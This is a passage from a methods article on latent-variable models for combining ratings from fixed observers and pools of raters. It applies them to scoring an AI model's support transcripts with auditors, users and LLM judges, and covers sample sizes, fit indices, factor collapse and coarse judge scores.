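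C may correlate with the observer factors of the user and the probe, while M is uncorrelated with everything at the upper level. In the anchor model, the shared error c was a departure from the truth. C differs from c because C can also reflect the auditor's own mistakes.

The company could also make the pool the reference, as Koch and colleagues note. The auditor would then have an observer factor, and the judges would have only their own deviations from the pool.

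### How far more judges help

Let the variance of one judge's true score be 1. The auditor's true score predicts 0.36 of it, 0.34 is common to the pool, and 0.30 belongs to the individual judge. Averaging n judges divides only the last part by n, so the squared correlation between their mean true score and the auditor's is

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.34 + 0.30/n)

| Judges per transcript | Squared correlation with the auditor | Reliability as a measure of the pool's average |
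|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The average of five judges measures the pool's view very well, but the auditor's score still predicts less than half of the variance in that average. As more judges are added, the predicted share rises towards 0.36/0.70 = 0.51, the consistency of the pool as a whole. Random error in the judges' marks slows this rise but does not change the limit. If each mark has an error variance of 0.25, the predicted share is 0.29 for one judge and 0.44 for the average of five.

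The effective number of votes describes how much judges' errors overlap, whereas this calculation also requires a reference observer. C, like any observer factor, may contain valid information as well as distortion, so a limit of 0.51 is not necessarily a poor result.

If an analyst averages the judges first and then fits the model for fixed observers, the result depends on the number of judges. If the company used three judges per transcript in May and eight in June, the pool's apparent consistency would rise from 0.45 to 0.49, although the judges had not changed.

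Using a single judge to represent the pool also understates biases that the pool shares with other observers. Suppose the users' true scores correlate at 0.60 with the auditor's and at 0.55 with the pool's average. The correlation between C and the users' observer factor is then 0.21. With a single judge it would be 0.16, because the judge's own deviation is unrelated to the users' scores.

The model may improve the scores of individual targets much less than it improves our understanding of the observers. In *Evaluating a Novel Method of Scoring Multirater Assessments of Leader Competencies*, Furr, Jeong and colleagues (2024) studied ratings of nearly 17,000 managers by almost 150,000 people, including the managers themselves, their bosses, peers and subordinates. Scores based on a latent-variable model overlapped considerably with simple averages and predicted outcomes only slightly better.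 Their model defined the trait by what all raters had in common rather than by one reference observer, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, the company should check whether its model-based scores rank transcripts differently from plain averages before replacing the averages.

### How much data the model needs

With two marks per observer, the company's model has 31 free parameters:

- 8 means or intercepts
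- 8 error variances
- 4 loadings
- the variance of the judges' own deviations
- 10 variances and covariances of the four upper-level true scores, which belong to the auditor, the user, the probe and the pool

Koch and colleagues simulated 116,000 data sets with 100 to 500 targets and 2 to 20 raters per target, using a version of the model for repeated measurements. Every run converged. About 2% produced warnings about impossible estimates, nearly all when the observers agreed strongly. The parameter estimates were accurate on average, but some standard errors were off by more than 10%, mainly with only two raters per target. Koch and colleagues recommend at least five raters per target and at least as many targets as free parameters.

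By this rule the company has plenty of transcripts, but three judges per transcript is too few. The simulated data also followed the fitted model exactly, so meeting the rule does not protect against a wrong model. Even under these conditions, the chi-square test of fit was slightly too lenient.

### When the same judges score many transcripts

In a crossed design, the values of M are no longer independent from one transcript to the next. *A Cross-Classified CFA-MTMM Model for Structurally Different and Nonindependent Interchangeable Methods* splits it into two parts:

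M_rt = R_r + I_rt

R is the judge's general leniency, and I is the judge's particular view of one transcript. For example, a teacher named Dave rates students 2 points higher than the average teacher does. John's average rating is 3, so we expect Dave to give him a 5. If Dave dislikes John and gives him a 1, the interaction I is −4.

The paper applied this model to teachers' ratings of students' academic interest and their confidence in their own ability. The sources of the true variance in a single teacher's ratings were:

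| Source | Interest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| View shared by teachers but not by the student | 24–33% | 23–27% |
| Teacher's general leniency | 23–28% | 13–14% |
| Teacher's view of the particular student | 41–52% | 57–60% |

The students' self-reports accounted for only 2 to 3% of this variance and 6 to 10% of the variance in the average view of all teachers. Correcting for each teacher's leniency would therefore have left most of the disagreement.

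In the company's example, suppose the individual variance of 0.30 consists of 0.10 for general leniency and 0.20 for views of particular transcripts. If the same five judges score everything, their average leniency is the same for every transcript, so it does not affect correlations across transcripts. The squared correlation with the auditor is then 0.36/(0.70 + 0.20/5) = 0.49 instead of 0.47, and the limit is still 0.51.

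The model assumes that raters are sampled independently of targets. According to the paper, this assumption probably did not hold for the teachers, who could only rate students in their own classes. The company can meet it by assigning judges to transcripts at random, but would violate it by sending the difficult cases to its most expensive judge.

As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests 100 targets and 100 raters, with about five ratings for each. Few companies have 100 different language model judges, and a company with five should treat them as fixed observers.

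### Reports that repeat over time

The company may want to track its assistant's behaviour from month to month. A finished transcript does not change, so the target must be something that can be observed again each month, such as a topic of conversation. Suppose the company sorts its conversations into 150 topics and has all observers report on each topic every month. T, C and M then each have a value for every month.

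If the topics' C values correlate highly from month to month, the judges keep differing from the auditor on the same topics. The company can calculate this correlation even if it draws new judges each month, provided the pool stays the same. The correlation of M over time shows how stable individual judges' views are, and Koch and colleagues point out that it typically requires the same raters on every occasion. If a provider updates the model behind a judge, that judge no longer counts as the same rater.

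Comparing averages over time also requires the auditor's intercepts and loadings to stay constant. If the auditor became 0.5 points stricter in March and b_J were 0.6, the judges' expected scores would fall by 0.3 while their actual scores stayed the same, so the judges would appear to have become more generous. The auditor could guard against this by marking some old conversations again without seeing the earlier marks.

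*A Multimethod Latent State-Trait Model for Structurally Different And Interchangeable Methods* (Koch, Schultze and colleagues, 2016) separates the lasting part of each latent variable from the part specific to one occasion. If C has the same variance every month and correlates at 0.8 between any two months, 80% of its variance is stable. The company could then measure each topic's typical deviation once and correct for most of it afterwards. If the correlation were 0.2, the company would need the auditor's marks every month.

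### Self-reports, people and judges on 25 models

A study from June 2026 has the kinds of observer that a mixed model needs. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 language models 300 questions about their own behaviour, such as whether they refuse harmless requests, and repeated each question 30 times. The answers yielded five traits. Each model also answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, giving 2,500 behaviour samples. Three language model judges rated the samples, though each judge skipped those from its own provider's models, and 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of the samples.

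The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
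| Verbosity (adds preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and judges agreed moderately about how the models behave, but the models' self-reports were nearly unrelated to either. Noise in the human ratings cannot fully explain the mismatch with self-reports, because the correlation was slightly negative even for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was slightly below average on guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

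The models' self-reports were also consistent, giving nearly the same profile each time. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with multiple-choice scenarios instead of agreement scales, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated. An analyst could not use the two formats as indicators of one self-report factor, because they do not measure the same thing.

Responsiveness is the most interesting case for a mixed model, because the judges' scores seem to share something with the self-reports that people's scores do not. If one common quality caused all three sets of scores, with positive loadings, the correlation between self-reports and people's scores would be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, but the 95% interval for the shortfall ran from −0.07 to 0.36, so a single common quality remains possible. A direct test of whether self-reports correlated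 more strongly with judges' scores than with people's gave p = 0.04, but with five traits to choose from, at least one would give a result like this by chance about one time in five.

The study has many samples, but each AI model has only one self-report score per trait. Any comparison with self-reports therefore has 25 targets, and effectively fewer because some models share a developer. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 AI models. Even a mixed model for a single trait, with two marks per observer and separate pools of people and judges, would have 23 parameters. Twenty-five targets barely meet the rule of one target per parameter, and the simulations behind that rule all had at least 100 targets.

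The data are enough to estimate rough correlations between the three averages. They are also enough to estimate how much people differ in general leniency, since each person rated about six samples. The analyst cannot separate a person's lasting view of a sample from random error, because each person answered only one question per trait. Because the three judges were chosen by name, C would describe what those three have in common and would give little information about a wider pool. Ten of the 25 models came from a judge's own provider and had only two judges, so their averages are not quite comparable with the others unless the analyst corrects for the judges' severity.

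An analyst who left out the self-reports could use the samples as targets. About 300 samples have ratings from both people and judges, which is enough to model the people as a pool and the judges as fixed observers. However, these samples have about three human ratings each, fewer than the recommended five.

### Telling experts from crowd workers

A mixed model can also contain two pools, such as experts and crowd workers. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined how many members of each group an analyst needs before the groups look different. They took news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated, and turned the ratings into 1,000 pairwise comparisons. For each rater, the method estimates how often they answer "A", "B" or "tie" when the latent verdict is A, B or a tie. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair in both orders, so the method can separate the model's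 preference for a position from its opinion of the summaries.

| Experts | Crowd workers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The two raters' patterns are barely distinguishable |
| 1 | 3 | A crowd pattern emerges, but the expert's remains unclear |
| 2 | 4 | The difference between the groups is visible |
| 3 | 5 | The difference is visible in the full panel |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each group needs at least two members. This makes sense, because one expert is not enough to learn how much experts differ, however many summaries that expert labels. But the evidence for the exact number is weak. They judged the separation by eye, had no correct answers to compare it with, and did not try two experts with two crowd workers. The step that made the difference visible added one person to each group, so either addition could be responsible.

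Two experts would also be far too few to generalise to other experts. If experts' severities are normally distributed, the upper end of a 95% interval for their variance would be about 5,000 times the lower end.

Zhang and colleagues' description of the groups is also doubtful. They suggest that crowd workers call a tie when in doubt, whereas experts disagree in more varied ways, but the crowd workers chose "tie" less often than the experts did (13.9% of comparisons versus 15.9%).

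The groups' apparent accuracy depended on whether the language model was included. With human labels alone, the method predicted 68.9% of crowd workers' answers and 43.7% of experts'. Adding GPT-4o-mini changed these figures to 42.3% and 65.3%. Most of the change came from new estimates of how each rater errs, because the five crowd workers no longer dominated the latent verdict. BayesJudge has no reference observer, so adding a judge can change what counts as the correct answer. In the company's mixed model, the auditor's true score defines the trait, so adding judges does not change it.

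## How a wrongly chosen model shows itself

If the support company treats the auditor, the user and the probe as random draws from one pool, or gives each of them an observer factor without choosing a reference, the software may fail or return an impossible result, but it may also report an excellent fit. Geiser and colleagues counted how often each outcome occurred in their 2015 simulation.

### Four models and 864,000 fits

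Each simulated target had nine scores for one trait, three from each of three observers. In some data sets, the observers were random draws from one pool. In the others, one observer was the reference, and the other two had observer factors that correlated at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Geiser and colleagues also varied the number of targets (250 or 1,000), the reliability of the scores (0.6 to 0.8) and the share of true-score variance that came from the trait (0.1 to 0.9). They simulated 1,000 data sets for each combination, 216,000 in all, and fitted four models to each.

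| Fitted model | Free parameters | No convergence, pool data | No convergence, reference data | Impossible error variance, pool data | Impossible error variance, reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool model, with equal loadings for all observers | 15 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Reference model | 25 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Trait plus an uncorrelated factor for every observer, free loadings | 27 | 3.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
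| Trait plus a correlated factor for every observer (CT-CM) | 30 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 22.6% | 30.6% |

CT-CM also produced impossible correlations among its factors in 9 to 11% of runs.

These failures indicate too many parameters, not the wrong type of observer. The pool model and the reference model converged in more than 99% of runs even on the wrong kind of data, and CT-CM failed about equally often on both kinds. CT-CM must estimate nine quantities (three trait loadings, three factor variances and three factor correlations) from the six variances and covariances of the true scores. In the simulated data, all of an observer's scores depended on the trait and the observer factor in the same proportions, so they added no information.

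Sampling error can push the estimate of a small variance below zero, so a negative estimate does not prove that the model is wrong. *Matrix Decomposition-Based Approach to Estimate the STARTS Model* (2026) simulated a model that splits repeated measurements into a stable trait, a slowly changing part and a momentary state. Under every condition, all three standard estimation methods produced some variance estimates that were negative or practically zero. Such estimates became less common with more people and more occasions.

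### What the fit indices detected

Measures of fit compare the covariances that a model implies with those in the data. The chi-square test checks whether they match exactly. RMSEA measures the mismatch per degree of freedom, SRMR measures the size of a typical standardised residual, and CFI measures the improvement in fit over a baseline model. Geiser and colleagues accepted a model if the chi-square test was not significant at the 5% level, RMSEA and SRMR were at most 0.05, and CFI was at least 0.95.

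By these criteria, both models with a factor for every observer fitted all the data well, and the reference model usually passed on pool data too. Only the pool model often failed on data it was wrong for, and the chi-square test reliably detected this misfit only when the two observer factors correlated at 0.8. Using CFI also led to rejecting the pool model 43% of the time when it was correct and there were 250 targets.

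Most of the wrongly chosen models can reproduce these data exactly. The reference model can match any three true-score correlations, including the three equal ones that a pool produces. Both models with a factor for every observer can also match them. Fit indices cannot distinguish models that imply the same covariances, however many targets the analyst collects.

The pool model is different because it requires every pair of observers to correlate equally. If the trait accounts for half of the true-score variance of each of the two other observers, each correlates with the reference observer at 0.71. If their observer factors correlate at 0.5, the two correlate with each other at 0.75, so the pool model is nearly right. If the factors correlate at 0.8, the two observers correlate at 0.90, and the mismatch is easy to detect.

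A model can also fit real data well and still give nonsensical estimates. *Miyake Revisited* fitted a bifactor model, which has one general factor and separate factors for groups of scores, to 247 people's results on cognitive tests. The chi-square test was not significant (p = 0.163) and only CFI missed its threshold, yet one standardised loading was 14.72 and some variances were negative. *Accommodating flourishing and depressive symptoms into the bifactor (S–1) model* compared a model with a factor for every domain with one that had a reference domain, and their CFI, RMSEA and SRMR were the same to two decimals. The first model had anomalous loadings, but its chi-square was 85 lower with 17 more parameters, so an analyst who chose by chi-square would have preferred it.

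Larger samples do not necessarily help fit indices identify the correct model. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* describes a simulation in which the general factor affected the scores only through the specific factors, as in a higher-order model. Fit indices wrongly favoured the more flexible bifactor model in 64 to 72% of samples with 200 cases, and in 66 to 83% with 800.

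### When an observer's factor vanishes

Geiser and colleagues say that a factor has collapsed when none of its loadings differs significantly from zero. In models with a factor for every observer, this happened often on reference data, especially when the observer factors correlated strongly. They could not say what determines which factor collapses. For the model with uncorrelated factors, the answer follows from the true-score correlations. The general trait's share of observer A's true-score variance is

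r(A,B) × r(A,C) / r(B,C)

and A's own factor gets the rest. The table applies this to the simulated reference data, again with the trait accounting for half of the other observers' true-score variance.

| Correlation of the two observer factors | Share left for the reference observer's own factor | Share left for each other observer's own factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
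| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The factor with the smallest share is the most likely to collapse. In the simulation, the reference observer's factor did collapse most often at a correlation of 0.2, and one of the other observers' factors did at 0.8. At 0.5, the rates were about equal.

When an observer's factor collapses, the general trait changes meaning, even though the collapse may seem to show only that the observer has no view of their own. Without the observer factor, the trait is that observer's true score on a different scale. Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models*, which concerns research on a supposed general tendency to mental illness. One research team had dropped the specific factor for thought disorders because its variance was negative. Scores on the resulting "general" factor correlated at 0.997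 with scores on an ordinary thought-disorder factor. Heinrich and colleagues cite a review that found anomalous results in at least 50 of 82 bifactor studies.

In one study, 450 people answered questions about sadness, low appetite and poor concentration. Sadness correlated at 0.74 with poor concentration and at 0.52 with low appetite, and poor concentration correlated at 0.40 with low appetite. The formula puts the general factor's share of sadness at 0.74 × 0.52 / 0.40 = 0.96, which leaves hardly anything for a specific sadness factor. That factor did collapse, although the model fitted very well (p = 0.175). The general factor's scores correlated at 0.98 with those from a model that contained only the three sadness questions.

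### If the auditor's factor collapsed

The company's analyst might want a trait that reflects what the auditor, the user and the probe have in common, and so give each its own factor. As before, the auditor's true scores correlate at 0.6 with the user's and at 0.4 with the probe's. The result depends on the correlation between the user's true scores and the probe's.

| User–probe correlation | Trait's share of the auditor's true-score variance | Of the user's | Of the probe's |
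|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.24 | 100% | 36% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 120% | 30% | 13% |

At 0.24 the auditor's factor has zero variance, and the shares for the user and the probe equal their consistencies in the model with the auditor as reference. The trait is now the auditor's view, including any mistakes, though the company may still call it "general quality". At 0.20 the variance of the auditor's factor would have to be −20%, and the software would report a negative variance, set it to zero or fail.

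Chance alone can make the auditor's factor vanish or turn negative. Even if the true correlation is 0.30 and the marks contain no random error, this would happen in about 10% of samples of 250 transcripts and about 0.5% of samples of 1,000. Random error in the marks makes it more likely.

The trait can also change without a collapse. If the company replaced the user and the probe with two judges that correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.5 with the auditor, the trait's share of the auditor's variance would fall from 80% to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 28%, even though the auditor's marks stayed the same. If the auditor were the chosen reference, the trait would not change. When Heinrich and colleagues kept sadness as the reference and replaced the other two symptoms, the two versions of the trait correlated at 0.99. They recommend choosing the reference in advance on the basis of theory, because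 otherwise the sample determines it.

Some models fail only when the analyst adds outside information. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* reports that a model with a general factor and a factor for every group is not identified (different estimates fit the data equally well) if all loadings are equal and every factor may correlate with an outside criterion. The company could encounter this problem when it adds its refund records to a model that worked without them.

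### Coarse and skewed scores from AI judges

The 2015 simulation used complete, normally distributed data. Human ratings can be far from normal, and AI scores sometimes take only a few values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could mark Thai law essays in half-point steps, but all 15 of its marks on the essays that human examiners also graded were either 3.5 or 7.5. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), AI judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The Qwen judges gave mostly marks near 10, while the GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found scores bunched near the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred of two answers a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, partly because of ties.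 *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that other judges avoid the extremes.

The main results of the simulation should still hold for skewed scores, because they follow from the covariances. A model with too many factors will reproduce the covariances equally well, and a factor will vanish under the same condition. But the failure rates and the behaviour of the fit indices may be quite different.

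Coarse scores can also make similar observers look different. Suppose the underlying views of an auditor, a user and a judge all correlate at 0.6, but each reports only a pass or a fail. If the auditor passes half of the transcripts and the others each pass 90%, the user's and the judge's verdicts correlate at 0.32 with each other but at only 0.26 with the auditor's. The data would then be inconsistent with equal loadings, and the user and the judge would seem to share a view that the auditor lacks.

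According to *Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales* (2023), the fit indices are not greatly misleading if scores have at least five categories and are roughly normal. With skewed categories, treating the scores as continuous makes a model appear to fit worse than it does and biases the estimates and standard errors downwards. *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) reviews earlier simulations in which asymmetric scores made correct models look worse and wrong models look better.

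An analyst can instead use a model for ordered categories, which assumes a continuous impression behind each mark and estimates the thresholds between marks. *Recent developments in maximum likelihood estimation of MTMM models for categorical data* covers such models for several traits and observers. These models need enough data in each category. If two observers each give a mark of 2 to only 2% of the 1,000 transcripts, and their marks are independent, they will both give a 2 to the same transcript only 0.4 times on average. Liu, Liu and Okech (2026) warn in *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* that rare or empty categories can cause failed convergence and impossible estimates. Too many factors produce the same symptoms. Merging neighbouring marks often makes estimation more stable but discards information.

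Finer scores would avoid part of the problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* fits its model to the log-odds of each judge's preference instead of the verdict, which is possible if the provider discloses output probabilities. The company could also change the scale, but it would then have to repeat its tests, because Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* that a scale's width and position systematically affect judges' scores.

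The company can also replace the standard cutoffs with its own, a method that *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* reviews. It would simulate many data sets from its fitted model, with the same number of transcripts and the same skew, and refit the model to each. If the model fits the real data worse than it fits 95% of the simulated data sets, the fit would count as poor. The company should also simulate data from the rival model, to check whether the index can detect that the wrong model was chosen.

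### Symptoms, causes and remedies

No symptom in the table identifies a cause with certainty. The analyst should first check how many transcripts received each mark, since empty categories can produce several of these symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely mismatch | Other possible causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative variance or impossible correlation | A factor for every observer, though the observers are fixed | A true variance near zero, few transcripts or rare marks | Check the confidence interval, then fit a model with a reference chosen in advance. Do not simply set the variance to zero |
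| One observer's factor vanishes | A general trait plus a factor for every fixed observer | Chance, or an observer with no distinct view | Describe the trait as that observer's view, or choose a different reference for a stated reason |
| The data reject equal loadings or intercepts | The pool model, though the observers are fixed or come from several pools | Different use of a coarse scale, or draws that were not random | Test loadings before intercepts, then correct severity, split the pool or give each observer its own parameters |
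| Estimates change when one observer is dropped | A trait defined by whatever the current panel shares | An error that some observers share, or sampling error | Keep one reference observer and report the results with and without the dropped observer |
| The model does not converge | CT-CM or another model with too many free parameters | Observers that are almost unrelated, or rare marks | Remove parameters that the sampling plan does not justify, or collect more varied marks |
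| The model fails when an outside record is added | A trait and a factor for every observer, with equal loadings | Too few transcripts with a record | Use a reference model, in which one observer has no factor |
| Good fit and no warnings | Possibly none, but a wrong model can look the same | | Choose the model from how the observers entered the data, and check whether the conclusions survive under another defensible model |
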